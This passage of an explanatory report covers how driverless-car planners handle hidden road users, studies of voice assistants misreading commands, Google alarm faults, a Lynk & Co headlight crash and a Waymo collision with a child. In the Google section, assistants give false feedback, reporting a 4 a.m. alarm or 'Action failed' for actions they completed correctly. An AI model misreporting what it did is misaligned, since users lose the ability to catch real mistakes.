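With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 6 m/s², this gives:

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
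|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 3.80 m | 4.81 m | 8.61 m |
| 6.0 m/s (13 mph) | 3.00 m | 3.00 m | 6.00 m |
| 4.5 m/s (10 mph) | 2.25 m | 1.69 m | 3.94 m |

If someone steps out 6 metres ahead, a car travelling at 10 mph stops with 2 metres to spare, but one travelling at 17 mph hits the person at 5.6 m/s (about 12.5 mph). A Waymo driverless car braked from roughly 17 mph before it hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026.

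Solving the equation for *v* gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time:

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

For a distance of 6 metres, the safe speed is 6.0 m/s. It falls to 4.4 m/s if the reaction time doubles to one second, or to 4.7 m/s if a wet road halves the braking force instead. A designer who wants a margin for either would choose about 10 mph.

### Imagined road users

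One common method is to place an imagined road user, or "phantom agent", where a real one would be hardest to avoid. The planner repeats these steps several times a second:

1. Find the unknown areas from which someone could enter the car's path, such as a gap between parked cars.
2. Put a phantom at the edge of each area, as close to the car's path as a hidden person could be.
3. Give it a direction and a speed, such as 1.5 m/s for a pedestrian walking into the road.
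4. Choose a speed at which the car could stop or give way if the phantom were real.
5. Look again. If the sensors can now see the phantom's position and nobody is there, delete the phantom or move it back to the new edge.

*Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) applies this idea to a left turn across two lanes of traffic that has right of way. A stopped vehicle blocks the view, so the planner accounts for possible cars behind it. The car approaches cautiously and waits until the view clears. A comparison planner that is given the position of all traffic can determine in advance that it is safe to cross. Better planning alone therefore can't remove the part of the delay caused by the blocked view.

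A planner that assumes a hidden pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s doesn't protect a child who runs. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that a hidden car moves at a constant speed, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 m/s. Its planner calculates the risk from everywhere such a car could go and lowers its own car's speed limit as the risk rises.

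### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes every position that a hidden road user could reach. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, used it to plan around hidden obstacles whose starting state is known only to lie within certain ranges. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, describe a recent version:

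1. Treat every hidden position as possibly occupied by a vehicle moving at any speed from 0 to 20 m/s.
2. Project all these possible vehicles forward, with any acceleration from −8 to 3 m/s². The positions they could occupy form the reachable set.
3. As the car's view changes, delete the possibilities that would now be in plain sight.
4. Accept a planned movement only if the car could brake to a standstill afterwards without touching the reachable set. If no movement passes, carry out the last braking plan that did.

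The top speed assumed for anyone behind the van largely determines how cautious the car is. At 2 m/s, the reachable set extends two metres into the road after one second. At 4 m/s, it extends four metres and fills a typical lane.

Step 3 reduces needless caution. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) point out in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* that a planner that considers only its current blind area may guard against vehicles that could not have stayed hidden until now. Suppose a car saw 30 metres of empty side street a second ago, and a truck now blocks the view. A vehicle limited to 10 m/s could have travelled at most 10 metres in from either end, so the middle 10 metres must still be empty.

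Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s, where its view ahead shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car brakes at up to 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 25.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. To stop within 15 metres, it would have to slow to about 11 m/s.

The simulations tested three versions of the planner. The version that ignored hidden areas kept its speed and could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. Adding a last-moment safety check prevented the crash, but the car braked hard whether or not anything was there, then accelerated until the check stopped it again. The full planner slowed down early because it accounted for how little it would be able to see further on.

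Nyberg and colleagues say that their method guarantees collision avoidance, but the guarantee holds only if hidden road users obey the traffic rules and stay within the assumed limits, and if the sensors detect everything in their line of sight.

### Edging forward to see more

A car can also move to get a better view. Partially observable decision processes can account for what a movement would reveal, but Nyberg and colleagues note that practical solvers handle rare events poorly.

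Edging forward reveals much more of the crossing lane when the car is already near the corner. Suppose a building's corner is 3 metres to one side of the car's roof sensor, and the crossing lane is 4 metres beyond the corner. From 8 metres before the corner, the sensor can see 4.5 metres along the lane to that side. From 2 metres it can see 9 metres, and from half a metre it can see 27. Traffic at 10 m/s would cover those distances in 0.45, 0.9 and 2.7 seconds. But if the sensor is two metres behind the front bumper, the car's nose is already 1.5 metres past the corner when the sensor can see 27 metres.

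*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) models the encounter as a game between the car and a hidden road user that tries to cause a collision. The car moves forward only as long as it could still escape. The model has to assume a top speed for the hidden road user, because no car could escape one with unlimited speed. A rival planner that assumed the worst but did not account for the car seeing more later got stuck before the intersection.

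Moving sideways can help too. In *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions* (2024), a car shifts within its lane to get an earlier view of a crosswalk entry behind a parked car. Zheng and colleagues object that expert drivers normally keep to their path where the view is blocked. Their planner prepares one plan to make progress and another to fall back to safety. Both begin with the same half second of driving, so the car can wait for the next view before committing to either.

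### Collisions avoided and distance lost

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers the most informative comparison of cautious and incautious planners. The researchers added a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that starts out hidden to real traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For each encounter, they searched up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering for one that would avoid a collision. In "reactive" encounters, the car can still avoid a collision after the road user appears. In "anticipatory" ones, the search found a way to avoid it only if the car could see the road user earlier, so a real car would have to slow down in advance.

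The table shows the results for three planners with the same controller in 61 anticipatory encounters with pedestrians. Ma and colleagues measured the distance with the pedestrian removed.

| Planner | Collisions | Median distance in 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden areas | 100% | 40.9 m |
| Adds imagined hazards | 23.7% | 17.1 m |
| Drives slowly everywhere | 11.6% | 23.9 m |

Ma and colleagues chose these encounters because a car driving normally could not escape them, so the 100% is not an accident rate. In the 216 reactive encounters with pedestrians, the planner that ignored hidden areas collided in 6.5%, compared with 0.4% for the one with imagined hazards and 0.2% for the slow one.

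The slow planner had fewer collisions than the one with imagined hazards and also got further. One possible reason is that the imagined hazards are placed near parked vehicles and crossing lanes, while some of the simulated pedestrians come out of gaps in queues. The comparison also favours the slow planner because every scene contains a hiding place. On an open road, the slow planner would still aim for 30% of the normal speed, while the other planner would have no reason to slow down. When the hidden road user was a vehicle, the planner with imagined hazards got further, covering 49.3 metres to the slow planner's 36.7, but it had a higher collision rate, at 16.0% compared with 11.1%.

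A slow car can also avoid a collision by luck if it arrives after the pedestrian has crossed. In 16 of the 61 encounters, the pedestrian stood still until the car came near, which removes most of this advantage. The planner that ignored hidden areas hit all 16 of these pedestrians, the one that planned for imagined hazards hit four, and the slow one hit two. The sample is small, but the benefit of caution evidently did not come only from changing the car's arrival time.

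Other studies report shorter delays. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses phantom agents to set the car's speed limit. Crossing an intersection took 1.48 times as long as it did without occlusion awareness, and the average collision rate fell by a factor of up to 6.14.

Zheng and colleagues simulated one busy intersection where buildings and other vehicles blocked the view. A version of their planner that ignored hidden areas crashed. The full version crossed in 12.5 seconds, while two rival planners that also avoided a crash took 16.4 and 17.9 seconds. This suggests that better planning can recover some of the time lost to caution. The study doesn't measure how much time caution added, because the version that crashed has no crossing time to compare, and a single scenario can't establish a collision rate.

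### When caution is worth the time

The main objection to these methods, stated in *Active Visual Perception* (2025), is that a planner that treats every hidden region as occupied may stop unnecessarily or get stuck. City streets have parked cars along most of their length, so this could happen almost anywhere.

Ma and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much delay caution adds for each collision it prevents. At the speeds in the table, the planner with imagined hazards would take about 9.6 seconds to cover the 40.9 metres that the incautious one covers in four, a difference of 5.6 seconds. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in this unavoidable way once in every 10,000 passes. The cautious planner prevents about 76% of the resulting collisions, so it adds about 20 hours of delay, spread over many trips, for each one it prevents. Most people would accept that delay. If a pedestrian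 steps out only once in a million passes, the delay rises to about 2,000 hours, and whether it is worthwhile is less obvious.

The recordings suggest that such encounters are rare. Ma and colleagues replayed 33,648 recordings with a simulated car in place of the original and found only three conflicts that met their criteria. The car could have avoided all three after the road user appeared.

One reply to the objection is therefore to estimate how likely someone is to be there. *Don't double it* (2026) builds on models that divide the hidden area into a grid and predict the probability that each cell is occupied. It adds separate predictions for cars, pedestrians and bicycles. Tan and colleagues note that such methods learn from traffic data, so the car need not slow as much for a gap where people seldom appear as for one beside a busy crosswalk.

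Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, show how context can enter the estimate. They calculate the probability that a pedestrian will emerge as

P(emergence) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*w*·*z*))

where *z* lists the density of parked cars and visible pedestrians, and the distances to the crosswalk, the nearest parked car and the nearest visible pedestrian. The weights *w* determine how much each clue counts. The car slows to a set fraction of the speed limit when the probability passes a threshold, and the threshold depends on whether the place lies within its emergency stopping distance or only within its comfortable one. Koç and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of learning them from data. They also did not include schools, but a designer could add a school and its closing time to the list,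 so that the car slows beside parked cars there at three in the afternoon and not at midnight.

In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019), an autonomous car infers from a nearby human driver's behavior whether a pedestrian is crossing out of its view. If the human driver doesn't slow down, the car keeps going, while an always-cautious planner slows anyway. This works only if the human driver can see any pedestrian who is crossing and is paying attention.

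In all these estimates, a model can assign a low probability to the one gap where a child is about to run out. Reachable sets are attractive mainly because they don't depend on such a probability. But someone still has to judge likelihood when choosing the top speed. Ma and colleagues allow simulated pedestrians up to 12.3 m/s, Usain Bolt's peak speed, and a planner that assumed someone that fast could be behind every van would hardly move. *Safe, Deterministic Trajectory Planning for Unstructured and Partially Occluded Environments* (2021), a study of parking areas, claims safety only if pedestrians stay below a certain speed. It must also assume that a visible pedestrian won't suddenly turn towards the car, since otherwise the car could never pass one.

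A reasonable compromise would use learned probabilities except near schools and playgrounds, where it would use reachable sets based on the speed of a running child. None of these studies tests that combination.

### Whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones

A collision rate from a simulation depends on the simulated people as well as the planner. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's standard pedestrians were in a collision in 23.3% of 2,000 runs. Under the same conditions, pedestrians designed to behave more like people were in a collision in 7.5% of 10,000 runs, which is still more often than in real traffic. Changing only the pedestrians cut the rate by a factor of three, as much as some planner changes do.

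Many simulated pedestrians behave in simple ways. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025), pedestrians come out from behind a truck at random times and cross at a constant 1 m/s. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses five harder patterns, including a pedestrian who hesitates, one who turns back and one who speeds up suddenly when the car is close. These patterns test a planner more thoroughly, but a collision rate averaged over them would match the rate on real streets only if people behaved in each way as often as the simulation assumes.

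Koç and colleagues based their simulated pedestrians' speeds on measurements of real people, with a mean of 1.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s. In a normal distribution with those values, only about one pedestrian in 160 moves faster than 3 m/s. People who emerge suddenly from between parked cars are probably running more often than that.

Real pedestrians may also hear the car and stop, or see it slow down and decide to cross. The pedestrians added to Ma and colleagues' encounters follow a fixed path once they start moving, so some of the collisions might not happen on a real street. The simulations could instead underestimate the risk. If people learn that driverless cars slow down beside parked vans, they may step out less carefully, and no recording of past traffic would show that change.

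The simulations also make detection too easy. Zheng and colleagues and Nyberg and colleagues both assume accurate sensing within the car's view. Ma and colleagues count a road user as visible once part of it has been in a clear line of sight for three frames, or about 0.3 seconds, and date its appearance from the first of those frames. Real detectors often need longer when an object is partly covered. Ma and colleagues tested delayed responses in 484 reactive encounters. The car could still escape in 85% of them if it began to respond 0.3 seconds late, and in 78% if it began 0.5 seconds late.

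These collision rates also don't distinguish a touch at walking pace from an impact at 30 mph, so they probably understate the value of slowing down. But the surrounding vehicles in Ma and colleagues' simulation repeat their recorded movements and can't react. If a car brakes for an imaginary child, the driver behind might brake too late, change lanes or hit the car, and this kind of simulation can't show how often each would happen.

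## Reports of voice assistants misreading commands in use

Researchers control the input an agent receives in experiments and simulations, but people using voice assistants phrase commands however they like, often in noisy rooms or moving cars. Nobody outside the company that runs the assistant sees most of the resulting failures. Two studies collected them systematically, one by asking people what they remembered and the other by watching them. Most evidence of more recent faults comes from complaints and news reports.

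### Failures that people remembered

For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 accounts of failures from 107 people in the United States who used a voice assistant at least once a week. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant was asked about three kinds of failure, drawn at random from a list of twelve. If they could recall an example, they described what they had said, how the assistant had responded and what was happening around them.

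One failure closely resembles the timer case, in which the word "minutes" was lost. A user asked for the product of 54, 39, 33 and 22, but the assistant cut them off and answered "54 times 39 times 33 is 69,498". That is the correct product of the first three numbers, but the product of all four is 1,528,956. Because the assistant repeated the numbers it had used, the user could tell that one was missing.

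Some wrong replies were harder to recognize than others. A person watching a mixed martial arts fight asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning one of the fighters, and the assistant said that Johnny Walker was founded in 1865. That mistake is obvious because the answer describes a whiskey company. Another person asked when a Taco Bell closed, and the assistant said 1 a.m. Nothing in that reply suggested an error, and the person learned only after driving there that the restaurant had closed at 11:30 p.m.

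Misunderstandings were the most common kind of failure in the collection, with 38 examples, and cut-off speech was among the rarest, with seven. Because the researchers asked about all twelve kinds equally often, these counts show roughly how easily people could recall an example of each kind, not how often each kind occurs. Memory is also selective, as none of the 12 people interviewed separately mentioned the assistant failing to respond to its wake word, although the collection includes 25 such cases.

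To measure the effect on trust, Baughan and colleagues showed 268 other people one failure of each kind and asked them to imagine that an assistant they had used before had made the mistake. The table gives their average confidence, from 0 to 100, that the assistant could respond accurately to commands.

| Failure | Confidence in the assistant's ability |
|---|---|
| Chose the wrong reading of an ambiguous request | 62.6 |
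| Started listening when nobody had called it | 57.9 |
| Cut the speaker off | 48.7 |
| Gave incorrect information | 44.0 |
| Misheard a word | 42.3 |
| Did not respond to its wake word | 41.2 |
| Kept listening after the speaker had finished | 38.5 |

Participants rated only assistants that had made mistakes, so the scores compare failures with each other and don't show how far trust fell. The situations were also hypothetical, but the order of the scores is still informative. People were most forgiving of ambiguity, and Baughan and colleagues report that users tended to blame themselves for it. They were least forgiving when the assistant kept listening, which they considered a waste of time.

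Trust is therefore a poor guide to which failures do the most harm. Listening too long wastes a few seconds, but stopping too early may lose the word that determines what the command means. Given the trade-off Lea and colleagues measured, a designer who tried only to maximise trust would probably make the assistant stop sooner and cut off more speech.

The interviews suggest that people usually regain trust in an assistant by using it for tasks where a mistake would do less harm. One interviewee, whose assistant sometimes chose the wrong contact, selected contacts by hand for the next few calls, then tried a voice command again while holding car keys. Others kept asking for music but typed difficult searches. In the survey, people who had just read about a failure rated their trust in the assistant at 3.3 out of 5 for playing a song, 2.3 for texting a coworker and 1.6 for transferring money.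 They may have been reluctant to let an assistant move their money in any case, but the pattern is sensible, because people who can't judge how likely a misreading is can still limit the harm it would do.

### Medical questions put to three assistants

Watching people use an assistant reveals mistakes they don't notice. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018), in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, had 54 adults ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant medical questions in a laboratory between December 2017 and February 2018. Each participant received two medication problems and one emergency per assistant. In one problem, a person with a headache wants to know what to take, but is allergic to nuts, has asthma and takes a blood thinner.

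Participants read the problem, handed it back and questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. They then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist used a scale from no harm to death to rate the worst harm that could result if someone acted that way, perhaps repeatedly.

Of 394 attempts to solve a problem, 168 ended with the participant naming an action. The raters judged that 49 of those actions could have caused harm and that 27 could have been fatal. The breakdown by assistant, with the totals and shares worked out from the published figures, looks like this:

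| Assistant | Problems attempted | Ended in an action | Potentially harmful | Harmful share of actions | Median trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 18% | 1 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 35% | 4 |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 27% | 6 |

Siri led to the most harmful actions, mainly because it led to the most actions overall. A somewhat higher share of the actions that Google Assistant led to were harmful, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Alexa did little harm because it was rarely useful. Participants' trust in an assistant did not protect them from harm. They trusted Siri most, partly because it showed them a transcript and a list of web pages to choose from.

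Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail. They blamed the assistant alone in 13, the user alone in 20 and both in 11. In the most common pattern, which occurred in nine cases, the user left out part of the problem and got a correct answer to the incomplete question. A pharmacist asked what to take for a headache would first ask about other medicines. But in 24 of the 44 cases the participant began with a complete and correct question, so telling users to be more precise would have prevented fewer than half of the cases.

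When a voice assistant mishears a command, the user may naturally repeat it in simpler words and leave out context the assistant needs. One participant described a man who had clutched his chest and fallen down. Siri garbled the sentence and searched the web for something about "Watertown". The participant then asked what to do "if a guy falls down", without mentioning that the man had clutched his chest, a sign of a possible heart attack. Siri transcribed this question correctly but gave advice about falls, which was to keep him still and press a clean rag on any bleeding.

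In another case Siri set an unwanted alarm, years before the 2023 reports of timers turning into alarms. The participant said they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for chronic back pain, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri replied that it had set a "chronic back pain" alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that they could drink until then. The raters judged that doing so could be fatal, because combining alcohol with opioids is dangerous.

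Siri accurately reported what it had done, but the participant expected an answer to a question and interpreted what they heard as one, so the reply didn't alert them to the mistake. A speaker can evidently miss a mistake even after hearing the assistant clearly announce it.

The percentages don't measure how often assistants cause harm in everyday life. Nobody acted on the advice, the raters assumed the worst case, and the researchers acknowledge that they wrote problems beyond the assistants' abilities. Only eight of the participants used an assistant regularly. But the study probably understates how often speech recognition fails, because it admitted only native English speakers after a pilot found extremely high rates of misrecognition for everyone else.

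The assistants it tested are also more than eight years old, and Google has been replacing Assistant with Gemini, which is built on a language model. Results varied widely even among older systems. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a later study, cites earlier tests on topics from vaccines to first aid in which assistants gave incorrect information between 8% and 86% of the time. More recent records of everyday use, such as Schneider and colleagues' smartwatch data, cover many more requests but don't show what people did with the answers.

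### Why complaints don't give a failure rate

Complaints can't show how common a fault is, because nobody counts the commands that worked.

Complaints alone don't show how often a voice assistant misreads commands, because the total number of commands and the share of affected users who post are usually unknown. Suppose people give an assistant 100 million timer commands in a day, and ten users post about a misread timer. If one affected user in a thousand posts, there were 10,000 failures, or one in 10,000 commands. If one in ten posts, there were 100 failures, or one in a million commands.

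The faults people post about are also not a fair sample. People are more likely to post about a fault that makes a good story, such as an alarm at 3 a.m., or one where the assistant's reply explains the mistake and can be quoted. People who blame themselves for an ambiguous request, as users in Baughan and colleagues' study tended to, have little reason to complain, and those who never notice a mistake can't report it. Most of Bickmore and colleagues' participants who chose a harmful action presumably believed they had found the answer, and would not have known otherwise if the researchers had not been checking.

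Companies could count some of these silent errors from their own records, without relying on user reports. For example, Apple could search for transcripts that begin "set a timer" where the assistant set an alarm instead. This search would miss commands where the word "timer" is missing from the transcript.

### Google's alarm and timer faults

In 2026, news outlets reported three faults that affected alarms and timers in Google's assistants. Any of them could look to a user like a misread command, but the assistant may have understood the command correctly each time.

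In April, Android Authority's *Nest Hub bug confuses it between AM-PM, but Google is on it* (2026) described a complaint about the Nest Hub, a smart speaker with a screen. At 1 p.m. its owner asked for an alarm at 4, and the device said it had set one for 4 a.m. It said the same when asked for an alarm "in three hours", which could only mean 4 p.m. But the device had set the alarm for 4 p.m., and its screen showed that time. The owner's smaller Nest Mini answered correctly. Android Authority found few similar complaints, but Google confirmed the problem and said it had identified a fix.

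PhoneArena's *Why some Pixel and Android users are experiencing alarm/timer confusion* describes a similar fault on phones. Gemini set the requested alarm or timer but displayed "Action failed" and suggested using the Clock app instead. PhoneArena says, without naming a source, that Gemini stops waiting for the Clock app's confirmation too soon. If that is right, the software treats a missing confirmation as proof of failure, much as the car in the earlier example treated a missing detection as proof that the roadside was empty. An accurate message would have been "I couldn't confirm that your timer is running."

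Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm* that for several days in August, some of Google's home devices ignored commands such as "set an alarm for 8:30 AM". Some users found that alarms on the exact hour still worked. Others had to ask for an alarm first and give the time when prompted, and one got the command to work by saying "Hey Google, hi" before it. The fault affected the older Google Assistant, Gemini for Home and a Lenovo device, which suggests the problem was in Google's own systems rather than in one speaker. Google announced a fix within hours of acknowledging the complaints.

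The cause of the August fault isn't public. The trouble with 8:30 could mean the software failed to interpret times with minutes, which would be a language problem. But a greeting wouldn't obviously help with that, so a fault elsewhere in the service seems at least as likely. It would be a mistake to count this as a misinterpretation without evidence that the assistant assigned the wrong meaning to a command.

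These problems need different fixes. Better language understanding may prevent a misread command, but it won't help if the software interprets a command correctly and then fails to carry it out. The Nest Hub and the phones had a third problem, false feedback, in which the agent did what the user wanted but reported something else.

False feedback matters even when the alarm goes off at the right time, because users rely on the same feedback to catch real mistakes. If a device says "4 a.m." every time it correctly sets an alarm for 4 p.m., its owner can't tell from that report when it has mistakenly set one for 4 a.m.

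Occasional false reports also do damage. Suppose a device mistakenly sets one in 100 afternoon alarms for the morning, and always truthfully announces the morning time when it does. If it also announces the wrong half of the day for one in ten of its correct alarms, only about 9% of the announcements that sound wrong come from real mistakes. The owner will probably start ignoring them. In the earlier timer example, acting at once was better than asking only if the speaker caught more than 62.5% of mistakes, and few people would stay that vigilant if most announcements that sounded wrong were false.

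A user who believes a false "Action failed" message may also set the timer again and end up with two. A second timer is a small nuisance, but repeating an order or a payment would cost money. Gemini's message did at least send people to the Clock app, where they could see the timer running. The Nest Hub's owner could look at the screen, but someone calling out from across the room can't, and many smart speakers have no screen. To be useful, a confirmation has to describe the alarm the clock actually stored, and the user needs a way to check it.

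### A reading light and a pair of headlights

On 25 February 2026, a misread command contributed to a car crash in China. Someone in a Lynk & Co Z20, a small electric SUV sold in Europe as the 02, asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading light while the car was travelling at speed on an unlit highway. The assistant switched off the headlights as well.

The driver repeatedly tried to turn the lights back on. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the assistant replied that the "operation could not be completed". The car then hit a guardrail. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, reported that nobody was hurt.

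The evidence for this incident is unusually good because it includes both a dashcam video of the crash and an acknowledgement from the company (Ismail, *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, 2026). Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) reports that Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co sales executive, confirmed that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20.

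Reports disagree on the details of the crash. Internet Info Agency first placed it in the early hours of 25 February, but in its 8 March summary moved it to that evening. In most accounts, the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) says a passenger triggered it by accident. Some accounts place the guardrail on the right side of the road and others in the middle.

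Accounts also differ on the exact words of the command. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) gives it as "turn off the reading light". Internet Info Agency reported it on 1 March as "turn off all reading lights", which the software took as "turn off all vehicle lights". These are English versions of a Chinese sentence, so translation may explain part of the difference.

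The likely cause depends on what the speaker said. If the command was "all reading lights", the assistant only had to miss the word "reading" to get a command for every light, and the crash would have begun in much the same way as the Siri failures. If the command was "the reading light", the assistant must have expanded a request for one lamp to all the lights in the car, which suggests a problem in language understanding. The published accounts don't include the car's own transcript, so it's unclear which happened.

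Context should have ruled out the dangerous reading in either case. The car was moving fast at night on an unlit road, where almost nobody wants the headlights off. A car can measure its speed and the light outside, so the assistant could probably have had the information it needed to interpret the command correctly. Either the software didn't pass that information to the assistant or the assistant didn't use it.

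The failure to restore the lights made the first mistake much worse. At 100 km/h, a typical highway speed, a car covers about 28 metres per second, so it travels nearly 140 metres in the dark during a five-second exchange with a voice assistant. Switching headlights on by mistake does little harm, so a designer has good reason to make "lights on" the easiest command to carry out. Yet the Z20 apparently carried out a doubtful command to turn the lights off and rejected a clear one to turn them on.

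The driver also had no obvious switch to reach for. Auto.cz's *Pozor na to, co v autě říkáte*, a Czech article on the crash, says that the Z20's light controls are in its touchscreen. Some owners told Gasgoo that they had long known about the flaw and had found that they could work around it by pulling and holding the high-beam lever. A driver who has just lost sight of the road is unlikely to discover this in time.

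### Why the fix doesn't need better language understanding

Lynk & Co apologised on 26 February and sent out a software update. According to Mu Jun, drivers can now turn off the headlights of a moving car only by hand. Internet Info Agency reports that the update covers every Z20 and installs itself when the car is online.

The fix works because the software refuses any voice request to switch off the headlights while the car is moving, regardless of what the assistant thinks the speaker meant. Gasgoo calls this kind of check a "safety gate". The assistant may still turn "reading light" into "all lights", but the worst result should now be a reading lamp that stays on or a cabin that goes dark.

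Comparing expected losses supports always refusing spoken commands to turn off the headlights at speed. If losing the headlights at speed is 10,000 times as bad as having to use a manual control, the assistant should obey only if it is more than 99.99% sure that the driver meant the headlights. No assistant could reliably be that sure of a sentence spoken in a noisy car, especially when so few drivers ever want the headlights off at speed. Estimating the probability each time would almost always lead to the same decision as a fixed rule, and the fixed rule avoids the risk of getting the estimate wrong.

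Tests by owners of other cars show that the placement of the check matters. Ismail, citing the news site CnEVPost, reports that most of the cars the owners tried blocked a specific command to turn off the headlights, but some obeyed a vaguer one about all the lights. According to Internet Info Agency, the cars that accepted "turn off all lights" while being driven included Zeekr models and the Deepal S05. Tesla's assistant told drivers to park first, Xiaomi's required the car to be in Park, and XPeng's allowed the command only through a shortcut the owner had set up.

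Some manufacturers had probably blocked specific requests to turn off the headlights rather than the action itself, so a command for "all lights" counts as a different request and is not blocked. A check just before the lamps go out would catch every wording, including ones that no engineer had thought of. Matveev used the same principle in CAR-bench when he moved rules from the assistant's instructions into its tools.

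Zeekr's response was less clearly of this kind. According to Internet Info Agency, the company refined how its software recognises imprecise commands and began a review of safety-related functions across its models. Better recognition should make the mistake rarer, but another unexpected phrase could still turn the headlights off unless the company also added a check on the headlights. Zeekr's customer service had already said that its cars did not normally allow voice commands to turn off the headlights while driving, but the owners' tests contradicted this.

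These tests are better evidence than most complaints, since the owners chose the command and could immediately see whether the lights went out. They still don't give a failure rate, because owners whose cars behaved properly had less reason to post a video, and different software versions of the same model may behave differently.

A safety gate also protects only the functions that somebody has thought to put behind it. Headlights are an obvious candidate after a crash, but a manufacturer would have to decide separately about the wipers, mirrors and window demister, and work out when changing each one is dangerous. A car that has broken down on an unlit road needs its lights too, but the rule that Mu Jun described doesn't cover stationary cars. It also doesn't specify whether the assistant will now turn the lights back on when someone asks.

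People in China disagreed about how serious the defect was. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that it was a stage in the development of smart cars and not a failure of product quality. Some owners replied, in effect, that such a fault should never have reached the road, and other observers wanted a formal recall instead of a remote update. The update's speed is a strong argument in the company's favor, since the fix reached cars within about a day, while a recall would have left many unrepaired for weeks.

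Experts quoted after the crash wanted physical controls for essential functions, including lighting, which a software update can't add. China's industry ministry had recently introduced rules requiring physical controls for functions such as turn signals and wipers. A physical headlight switch that worked independently of the assistant would let the driver undo a misread command without relying on the assistant to understand a second one, though it wouldn't prevent the misreading.

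## Investigations of driverless cars that misread the road

When a voice assistant misreads a command, usually only the company that runs it can trace what happened. Driverless cars leave a fuller public record in the United States, where two federal agencies investigate their failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a recall, which for these cars usually means a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but can't require them.

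### No official case of a hidden stop sign

Neither agency appears to have published an investigation of an automated car that ran a stop sign because something partly hid it. It may still have happened. A car that runs a stop sign usually hits nothing, and the federal reporting rules cover only crashes. Even a crash report could easily leave out a branch in front of a sign. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, scored 970 Californian reports for how much context they recorded. The average was 0.97 for the broad outline of the crash but 0.48 for finer details of how the road users interacted.

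According to *Report 30270-6661* (2023) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, a car run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at a San Francisco intersection because someone had leaned a stop sign against a barrier near the corner. A pickup truck then hit it from behind, with no reported injuries. If a road crew had left the sign there after finishing work, the car recognised the sign correctly but obeyed an instruction that no longer applied.

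Other investigations cover parts of the problem. In Santa Monica, stopped vehicles hid a child, so the case concerns how a car drives when its view is blocked. In Austin, cars drove past stop signs that were in plain sight, so the failure was one of interpretation. An inquiry into Tesla's driving system concerns cameras that can't see the road well. None of these cases shows how often a branch keeps a detector from recognizing a sign.

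### A child between queued cars

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Its summary, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March based on video from the car and a school camera, instead describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign at the corner. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the Chevrolet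 Suburban ahead. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, *Report 30270-13850* (2026), also puts the stopped vehicles in the opposing lane and doesn't mention double-parking.

The correction changes what a careful driver should have expected. A driver can slow down for a single double-parked SUV and then speed up again. In a queue outside a school at drop-off time, any car may be about to let out a child, and a child could step into the road from any gap. A planner that accounts for hidden pedestrians only beside parked vehicles could overlook those gaps, as may have happened in Ma and colleagues' simulations. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's planner has this weakness.

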